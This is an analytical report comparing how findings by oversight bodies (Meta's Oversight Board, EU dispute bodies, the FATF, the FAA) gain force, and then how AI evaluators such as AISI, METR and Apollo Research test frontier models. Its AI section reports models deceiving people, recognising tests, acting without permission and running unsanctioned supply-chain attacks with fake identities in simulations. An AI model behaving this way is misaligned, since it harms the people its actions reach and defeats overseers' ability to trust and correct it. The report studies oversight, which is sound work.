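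In June 2026 the Board ruled for the first time on Meta's decision to disable a whole account. It upheld the permanent ban because the user had made severe threats, but it had "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts, according to the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2026). It proposed a dashboard showing users their violations and the part AI played in them, and appeals in which people could explain themselves in writing, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, notes that these were suggestions, not formal recommendations. Meta welcomed the ruling and promised a review, but the suggestions did not start the 60-day clock, and Meta's August table has no entry for them.

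The Board's statement on elections of 20 October 2026 set no deadline either. Meta had mistakenly removed an Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, before the midterm elections, and had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his country's campaign. The co-chairs described these as recurring failures. They also returned to a request the Board had made after Brazil's 2022 election, that Meta measure whether its election work succeeds and publish the figures. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had built a framework with eight "pillars". Sixteen months later, the Oversight Board (2026) pointed out that Meta still published counts of its activity, such as accounts removed, but no measure of how well any of it worked.

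### What a duty to reply changes

Writers who favour publicity over penalties can point to results. Since early 2025, Meta has let users who break a less serious rule for the first time complete a short course instead of receiving a strike, as the Board had recommended. Nearly 3 million people started the course in three months and at least 80 per cent finished, so about 2.4 million avoided a penalty. Meta also tells more people when it has removed their posts at a government's request. These notices rose by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram in a year, according to the *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

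Other results are harder to interpret. In 2024 Meta stopped removing every post that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", with the name of someone on the company's list of dangerous people. The Board's staff found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word was 19.5 per cent higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in September and October 2024, so people would probably have used the word more often under the old rule too. The change was still worth making, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

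Most of the successes were changes that were easy for Meta to accept. Labels, clearer notices and a shorter queue annoy few users, and some of them probably save the company trouble. Meta resisted recommendations about the names on the cross-check list, the account of a head of government and the rules that its chief executive had just announced. In the formula, r has exceeded b when b was small, but not yet when b was large. The capacity view explains some of the successes as well as publicity does, since in several cases the Board had told Meta about a fault that the company had no wish to keep, such as software that deleted breast cancer awareness posts.

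The Board admits to "frustrations and moments when hoped-for impact did not materialize", but argues that attention to a refused recommendation can still prompt a change later. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a campaign group in Brussels, told reporters that moderation on Meta's platforms had got worse since the Board began, and that effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster. His description of the trend is fair, but the Board cannot be responsible for decisions on billions of posts it never sees.

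Because Meta must answer every recommendation by a fixed date, anyone can count its refusals and see how long it spends "assessing feasibility". The Board also has staff who follow up on the replies, whereas nobody has followed up on the status reports that WTO members have heard for 25 years. But publishing a delay does little harm to Meta if no customer, advertiser or regulator reacts, and few users know the tracker exists.

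Publicity also depends on information, most of which Meta controls. After Meta wrongly removed posts about abortion, the Board asked for the data the company uses to judge how accurately it enforces its rules on violent speech. Meta did not provide it, so nobody outside the company knows whether those mistakes were isolated. The five-year review concedes that the Board "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

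### Europe's out-of-court bodies

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on how online platforms treat content and users, made outside review a legal right. Under Article 21, a user in the EU who disagrees with a platform's decision can take it to a certified out-of-court body. Eleven such bodies now exist. All are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*). The platform must deal with the body in good faith but does not have to carry out the body's decision.

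Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, was set up with money from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. According to its *Transparency Report*, it received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which about 12,400 fell within its remit, and made over 10,200 decisions. The Oversight Board would need over 150 years to issue that many at its 2024 pace. But in 72 per cent of the centre's cases, the platform had sent it nothing to review.

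When the centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the post. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour. It made 7,378 default decisions in the year. It disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the 2,907 cases it could review. People bring the decisions they think are wrong, so this figure is not the platforms' general error rate.

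| What the user disputed | Decisions | Made after seeing the content | Platform overruled, where the centre saw the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | Roughly 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| A post the platform removed | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A post the platform left up | More than 3,200 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The rows differ largely because of who holds the evidence. The centre can open a post that is still online from its link, without the platform's help, but only the platform has a copy of a deleted post or the last post from a banned account. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they could not find the content, or sent the user's profile text instead. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

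Denying access in this way undermines the decision as well as delaying it. In an ordinary court, a defendant who fails to appear loses and has to pay. Here the platform loses by default, pays the same fee as if it had taken part, and can leave the account closed. The public also can't learn from a default decision whether the ban was justified. Where the centre did see the content, it sided with the platform in about two-thirds of the suspension cases, so many default decisions probably favour users who had broken the rules. Platforms may have sent the cases they expected to win, however, which would make the true share of justified suspensions lower. The likelihood of such errors gives a platform a defensible reason to ignore default decisions, although it created the problem by sending nothing.

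Platforms also ignore decisions that the centre makes on full evidence. Three civil society groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 disputes over hateful posts that the centre was able to review. The centre agreed with the platform in about a third of them, which left roughly 700 decisions for platforms to carry out. It knew of only a handful that they had carried out, or about 1 per cent. In the rest, the platforms had rejected the decision or not answered. The true number may be somewhat higher, since platforms do not consistently report back.

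Some individual users have done better. Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture in March 2026, three months after the complaint, and TikTok accepted a decision in favour of a suspended Romanian user. YouTube sent its first content for review after the centre's October 2025 report and a new data-sharing agreement. Public criticism may have helped in YouTube's case, but the centre had also been negotiating.

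Demand keeps growing. The centre received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, and it found violations in 86 per cent of more than 1,000 cases about suspected scams that platforms had left online, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Sullivan and colleagues argue that lawmakers meant the fees to improve the quality of moderation, but that the present arrangement rewards quantity. Platforms pay in every case, so they save nothing by deciding correctly, and charging by the case gives the body a reason to want more cases.

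### How regulators have responded

Regulators have so far responded mainly with meetings and research. During 2026, platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the European Commission have been discussing a set of best practices, including how to share content. On 20 October the Commission held a workshop with the largest platforms on how they apply Article 21. On 13 November it published its *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which it had commissioned in 2025. The study found that the system works but needs clearer law, more consistent procedures and cooperation in good faith. It covers information exchange and the failure to carry out decisions, but does not judge whether any platform has broken the law. The Commission says it will use the results in supervising the platforms.

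The Commission can fine a large platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA. The law also requires these platforms to reduce the risks their services create for society, and it lists carrying out the decisions of out-of-court bodies as one way to do so. No single decision binds a platform, but one that ignored hundreds of decisions about hate speech could be asked to justify this under that duty. In March 2026 the Commission and national regulators asked the centre for evidence for their report on such risks, and the centre sent them the three groups' cases.

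In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the same law, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted access to public data. If it also fined platforms for withholding disputed posts, sending nothing would no longer be their cheapest option, and the centre could decide many more of its cases on the evidence.

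## Lists that close markets: money laundering and aviation safety

Platforms can ignore Europe's out-of-court bodies because they face almost no consequences for doing so. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, has no more power to compel anyone, but others act on its findings at once. On 30 October 2026 it removed four countries from its list of those with weak controls. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the US Treasury's financial crime unit told American banks the same day to take the change into account. On the market-access view, a finding that feeds into banks' daily work should be much harder to ignore than one that depends on the Security Council to act.

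### A standard-setter without a treaty

The G7 countries created the FATF in 1989. Its standards require governments to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and to prosecute laundering. The FATF has no founding treaty or court, and it cannot fine anybody. Its network, which includes regional sister bodies, covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026).

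Countries review one another. A team of about five experts, mostly officials from other members, spends around ten working days in the country under review. At least 27 weeks later, all the members discuss the team's report and have the final say on its wording. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, describes this process in detail.

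A country with serious gaps goes on the "grey list" if it agrees to an action plan with deadlines. The "black list" is for countries with grave weaknesses that have done too little to fix them. The FATF updates both lists every February, June and October. To get off, a country must complete all or nearly all of its plan and then pass a site visit, according to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*. The grey list had 22 countries in June 2026 and has 18 after the October removals. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on the black list.

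The FATF asks for very different treatment of the two groups. It wants banks everywhere to run extra checks on business with black-listed countries. It also wants countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as closing the accounts that North Korean banks use to make payments abroad. Some governments have written this into law in advance. In Malta, for example, a standing regulation sets out the checks that firms must apply when the FATF makes such a call, according to the FIAU's *FATF Public Statements* (2025).

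The FATF does not require extra checks for grey-listed countries, and it tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers, according to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator. Many banks do more than the FATF asks. A bank that handles a launderer's money risks a large fine, and a small country may not bring in enough business to pay for the extra compliance staff, so leaving can be cheaper. Lagarda and Verastegui add that many banks sort countries by risk using software that they typically update only when the official list comes out.

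### What a listing costs

The grey list does not impose any bans, so economists have looked for its effect in data on payments and investment. The main difficulty is that the problems that put a badly run country on the list may also drive investors away.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, started with data on 89 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies, from 2000 to 2017. They used a statistical method called lasso to select control variables from 2,842 candidates, based on measures such as American interest rates and credit ratings, keeping only those that helped to predict either a country's capital inflows or its listing. After allowing for these, they found that inflows were lower by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP around the time of a listing, with a plausible range of 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. A country that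 produces $10 billion a quarter would receive $760 million less.

That is a surprisingly large fall for a notice that doesn't ban anything. During the global financial crisis, only about a quarter of emerging economies had a bigger quarterly fall. The estimate is based on 28 listed countries, and it drops to 4.8 per cent if the period covers one quarter on either side of the listing instead of three.

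Most of the earlier studies that Kida and Paetzold reviewed found less of an effect. The studies' numbers are not directly comparable, because Kudrle (2009), Balakina and colleagues (2016) and Morse (2019) measured bank flows in different ways, Farias and de Almeida (2014) looked at foreign direct investment, and Collin and colleagues (2016) counted payments.

| Study | Countries and period | Effect of grey-listing |
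|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on bank flows |
| Farias and de Almeida | 36 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 2000–2006 | Foreign direct investment lower by 0.3–0.4% of GDP |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126, 2000–2015 | No consistent effect on total bank flows, but more money leaving |
| Collin and colleagues | All those on the SWIFT payment network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received; no consistent effect on payments sent |
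| Morse | 39, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows 15–16% lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 with full data, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86, 2000–2024 | Bank and capital inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate is probably the best of these, because it covers 45 listed countries and compares flows just before and just after the FATF published each list. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 per cent of quarterly GDP after publication. Bad government or a weak economy would not usually cause a sudden drop on publication day, so the listing is the likelier cause. Over a year, counting both lost inflows and money that left, the cost was about 1 per cent of GDP. The figure for money leaving is less certain, because Kida and Paetzold found that outflows fell at the time of listing.

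After a country complied and left the list, it recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflow, probably because banks are slow to reopen relationships they have closed.

### Who reforms

*"Black and grey" lists*, a page by Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, SAMIFIN, gives the FATF's own count. By October 2024 the FATF had reviewed 137 countries and publicly listed 112. Of these, 85 (76 per cent) had made the required reforms and been removed. Three of the other 27 were on the black list, and the rest had promised to carry out a reform plan. Ten more countries left the lists between October 2025 and October 2026, including South Africa, Nigeria and Monaco.

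The IAEA's contested cases took at least 15 years to resolve, and some never were. Countries have left the money-laundering grey list faster. Ivory Coast took two years, according to The Rio Times' *Ivory Coast Exits Money-Laundering Grey List* (2026), and Cambodia took four. Monaco was listed in June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026), and left after 28 months. Its financial regulator had grown from about 20 staff to nearly 80 in four years, so some of the hiring probably came before the listing, when Monaco could see it coming. Sixty salaries cost little compared with even a fraction of 1 per cent of GDP, although Monaco also had to change its laws and courts.

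Completing an action plan does not mean that there is less money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results do not address that question. Both working papers raise the possibility that some of the missing money moved into informal channels, where nobody checks it.

Reforms may not last either. In 2026 the FATF put Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Iraq back on its grey list, where all four had been in the 2010s. The FATF has tightened its tests since then, so their return does not prove that they went backwards. But it fits a criticism by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), reported by Lagarda and Verastegui, that listing can trap developing countries in repeated rounds of superficial compliance.

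Some countries are slow to act despite the list. In October 2026 the FATF told Vietnam to show real improvement by the next meeting or face further steps (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, Reuters). Iran has not carried out most of its 2016 action plan. It recently ratified the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing, as the FATF had demanded, but with reservations that the FATF considers far too broad.

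### Aviation: a rating and a route map

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for air travel and audits how well each country's regulator applies them. It publishes the results but cannot bar an airline from any country's airports. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar foreign airlines from US airports, and since 1992 it has rated foreign regulators against ICAO's standards. Those standards are "presumptively binding" on ICAO's members, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013).

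A foreign airline needs an American permit to fly to the United States. Before issuing one, the Department of Transportation asks the FAA whether the regulator in the airline's home country is competent, according to the FAA's outline of the programme. Category 1 means that the regulator meets the standards and Category 2 that it does not. The rating applies to the whole country, so a weak regulator harms even well-run airlines.

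Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American flights but cannot add new ones, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported when the FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019. American airlines also have to stop selling seats on those airlines' planes under their own flight codes.

Mexico lost its Category 1 rating on 25 May 2021, after an FAA reassessment that had begun the previous October. The timing was bad for Mexican airlines, because Americans were starting to travel again after the pandemic. OPSGROUP's *The Mexican Downgrade* (2021), written for flight crews and operators, predicted a big financial impact on these airlines. It described them as shut out of the American market, which overstates the penalty, since they could keep their existing flights. However, they could not add routes, while American airlines could, and Delta could no longer put its code on flights by its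 partner Aeroméxico.

Mexico's Congress changed the aviation law in the spring of 2023 to meet the FAA's objections, and the FAA sent experts to help the regulator. The FAA restored Mexico's Category 1 rating on 14 September 2023, nearly 28 months after the downgrade. India had regained its rating in 14 months, from January 2014 to April 2015. The Mexican case can support both the penalty view and the capacity view, because the lost routes gave the government a reason to act and the FAA's experts showed it how. Mexico had also been downgraded in 2010, for only four months, but the fixes it made then did not last.

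Lost routes are a weaker explanation for Malaysia's response. The FAA (2019) moved it to Category 2 that November, when only one Malaysian airline flew to the United States, and only to Hawaii. Malaysia fixed the problems anyway, so embarrassment, or the worry that other regulators would take notice, may have mattered more than the American market. Mexico, Malaysia and Costa Rica were back in Category 1 by April 2025, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), while Bangladesh and a group of small Caribbean states were still in Category 2. Bangladesh's national airline has wanted to fly to New York again for years, so a regulator without the means to improve is a more likely explanation than a government that doesn't care.

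### Who escapes the lists, and who pays

The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension was still in force in February 2026, according to FIAU's *FATF Public Statements* (2026). Ukraine has repeatedly asked for stronger action, but the FATF has never blacklisted Russia. Suspension keeps Russian officials out of meetings but does not require banks to do anything, so it harms Russia about as little as losing its vote at the OPCW harmed Syria.

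One argument on the merits for leaving Russia off the black list is that the list concerns controls on laundering, and Russia's 2019 evaluation was fairly favourable. But the FATF also decides by consensus, and its members include China and India. Banks act on the list without a vote, but the members must first agree on which countries to include.

The United States has never been on the grey list, although it received the lowest possible grade in its 2016 evaluation for failing to record who really owns companies. When Kida and Paetzold wrote, the nineteen grey-listed countries included no member of the G20. Two have since been listed, South Africa and Türkiye, so the FATF does not spare every large economy. Poor countries also tend to have weaker controls, so even a fair process would list more of them. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and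 give the poorest more time.

Pakistan's complaint of political bias is better founded than most. By June 2021 it had completed 26 of the 27 items on its plan, but the FATF kept it on the list until October 2022. In July 2021 India's foreign minister reportedly took credit for keeping Pakistan there. The FATF had a reason to wait, because the missing item concerned prosecuting the leaders of terrorist groups, but it was hard to persuade Pakistan that the review was technical when its main rival was claiming credit for the outcome.

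A listing mostly hurts importers whose payments take longer, families waiting for money from relatives abroad, and charities, rather than the officials who failed to pass a law. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that a listing cut bank inflows by 2.1 per cent of quarterly GDP in emerging economies and by 0.9 per cent in advanced ones. They also cite evidence from De Koker and colleagues (2023) that listed countries receive less development aid. The FATF asks banks not to disrupt aid and remittances, even to black-listed Myanmar, but it also asks them to examine every payment there more closely, and a bank can avoid the extra work by closing the customer's account.

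### What made these lists work

A list has force only if the country needs the access it would lose. Mexico needed its air routes to the United States, and Monaco depends partly on its banks. Iran had little more to lose from the black list, because American sanctions had already cut off most of its access to foreign banks. In the formula r + p × s > b, s therefore counts only what the country has not already lost.

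The people who control access must also be able to act without another vote. Banks, ports and the FAA all can, so p, the probability of a penalty, is close to 1 once the finding exists. This is why a modest penalty of about 1 per cent of GDP has changed the behaviour of so many governments that had no veto. Banks that act separately on the same list are also hard to lobby, because a government that persuades one still has to persuade the others.

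It also helps if a listed country knows how it can be removed. A grey-listed country has a written plan, regular reviews and a site visit at the end, and can expect to come off the list within a few years. Iraq had nothing like this while it was under Security Council sanctions.

Finally, whoever enforces the list must lose little by doing so. A global bank that drops a small country loses a little business and gets rid of a compliance problem. American airlines as a group lost little from Mexico's downgrade, since they could add flights that their Mexican rivals could not. This condition would limit the method even if nobody at the FATF played politics. No bank could drop China as easily, because the lost business would far outweigh the compliance trouble saved.

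## What AI companies and governments do with evaluators' findings today

Banks act on the FATF's lists without waiting for a vote, but a bad finding about an AI model triggers no similar response. Government institutes and private organisations test many of the leading models, often before the public can use them, but nearly all of these testers need the company's permission. There are two main exceptions. China's internet regulator assesses chatbots before they open to the public, mostly for forbidden content. Since August 2026, the European Union has had the power to demand access to a model and order a company to withdraw it.

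### Who tests the models

The British government founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Companies voluntarily give it access to their models, often before release. It publishes many of its results but cannot delay a release.

Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump has told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. CAISSI is officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

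Under an executive order, the government asks American companies to show it powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies may refuse. The administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot check what a company is supposed to do under the framework if its model does badly in testing.

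The national institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which took that name in December 2025. Its members, who include Britain, the United States, the EU and Japan, run joint testing exercises and compare methods. The network does not issue findings against companies. Neither does the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel summarises research in an annual report and has no right to examine models.

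Private evaluators work by agreement with each company. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might become. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which give it free use of their models, according to METR. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in studying whether models deceive the people using them.

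The terms of these agreements determine what the public learns. In early 2026 METR studied the risk that AI agents inside four companies might act against their owners' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies could redact the report and had a week's notice before publication. They also had a "silent exit" option, so a company that disliked how the work was going could have dropped out without the public knowing.

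| Body | Access to models | May it publish? | Can it stop or delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Voluntary, often before release | Yes | No |
| CAISSI (United States) | Voluntary, often before release | Yes, but the testing framework is secret | No |
| International network | None of its own | Methods and joint exercises | No |
| UN scientific panel | None | An annual report | No |
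| METR | Voluntary; close to an employee's at Anthropic | Yes, after redactions | No |
| Apollo Research | Voluntary | Often through the company's own report | No |
| European Commission | Can demand it | Yes, except for trade secrets | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have a veto over METR's reviews of its work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still written under that rule, although Anthropic removed nothing. On 15 October 2026, the company announced a new arrangement that gives METR staff "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six of them now have desks and equipment in its offices. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026),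 Anthropic can no longer block their conclusions, but it can still require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

By then METR was investigating how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. METR's data included training methods, computing power and the scores of unreleased models.

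In an estimate published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Most of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

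A doubling of the overall pace implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing power and experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that, on simple assumptions, AI must make researchers four to nine times as productive to double the pace. Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten, because the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

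According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible because an account of how one company doubled its pace would help its rivals. But Anthropic could give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing fact, and only METR and Anthropic know what is missing. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. It also listed, as far as it could, the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as necessary for getting a report at all, and wants Congress to subpoena the redacted evidence.

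METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures. Both versions were literally accurate, but the public one would have reassured readers, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

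Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, has a threshold that the company reaches when it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, provided that AI plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration looks likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that it had not.

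Anthropic's position changed over three versions of the prospectus it wrote while preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | The first prospectus warns that Anthropic may notice a speed-up only afterwards |
| 2 November | An amended version adds that this has happened before, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
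| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic's safety document for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concludes that the model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | A second amendment announces that Anthropic has met the threshold |

METR's report may not have prompted the announcement of 10 November, which came five days later. Anthropic had warned investors three days before METR published, and it attributed its decision to what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed in current ones. Its lawyers also had their own reason to be careful, because a company can be sued if its prospectus misleads investors. METR's staff had been asking questions since August and may well have influenced the company's thinking in private, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

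METR deserves credit for the public estimate and for showing that Anthropic's August report was more reassuring than the private evidence. Without that work, outsiders would also not know how much evidence Anthropic was withholding. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the argument missed the possibility of a large speed-up well before AI could do all the research. METR expected Anthropic to revise that report and published an updated review, but the August report still understated the acceleration.

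Neither METR nor the threshold could have stopped anything. On 10 November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and models, and doing more security research. It also recommends stricter steps for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to alone.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges also argues that METR is not properly independent, since METR itself acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges was writing in September, and the November reports weaken the argument about independence, because METR publicly contradicted its host. The argument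 about authority still holds, since Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes and would lose only some of its reputation.

### Findings heeded, disputed and bypassed

Companies have readily fixed faults that they themselves did not want. In 2025 the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws let an attacker take control about half the time. OpenAI repaired them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards.

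In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, which deceived people more often than any model Apollo had previously studied. Anthropic published the advice, released a later version and said that further training had largely solved the problem. Anthropic was still working on the model when it received the advice, so it gave up little by following it.

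The findings on GPT-6 Astra concerned a model that was closer to being ready for sale. After several AI systems had attacked real targets during security tests, AISI checked whether this OpenAI model would do the same in simulations. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model carried out such attacks in 29.2 per cent of the simulations, inventing fake identities to get its code accepted.

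OpenAI released the model, and AISI could only publish what it had found. But this is not a clear case of a company ignoring a finding, because AISI had switched off the filters that are supposed to block such attacks. Its test measured what the model would try without the filters, so it did not show whether a customer could get the model to carry out the attacks with them on.

OpenAI canceled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety standards. The model had sometimes misled users about what it was doing or acted without permission (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues*). This is the clearest case of bad results stopping a launch, and it came from inside a company. Internal warnings do not always work either. The New York Times reported in the same week that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings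 months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Sometimes a company releases a model before outsiders have reached a finding. When Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model often recognised that it was being tested. Good behaviour would therefore have proved little, so Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model. At the IAEA, by contrast, an inspector's inability to verify a state's declaration can itself lead to a referral. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave AISI access only afterwards, according to Time. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety pledge it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The same pledge required companies to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by then, missed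 its own later deadline in May and finished that August. None of these cases led to a penalty.

### Where the law comes in

In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means a company can break it without legal consequences.

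California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and it forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A voluntary threshold like Anthropic's therefore carries some legal weight there, although the company writes the framework and can amend it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

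The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers over general-purpose models, the kind that underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude:

1. It can require a company to hand over documents and other information.
2. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can order the company to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.
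4. It can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with sales of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of €1.5 billion. The fines also apply to companies that withhold information or refuse access, so a company cannot avoid a penalty by sending nothing, as platforms do with Europe's out-of-court bodies.

Companies have had duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

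The Commission does not seem to have fined anybody or recalled a model under these powers yet. Four months is too short to judge, since the Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act. Private evaluators' findings could also reach the Commission. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert it to a dangerous model, which can trigger an evaluation, and METR already gives technical help to its AI Office.

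## What leverage an international AI evaluator could hold

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw an AI model, but only within the EU. No international body can issue a finding against an AI developer or make anyone act on it. Several groups have proposed bodies that could. Most want outsiders to test the most advanced models, but they disagree about who should impose a penalty when a model fails.

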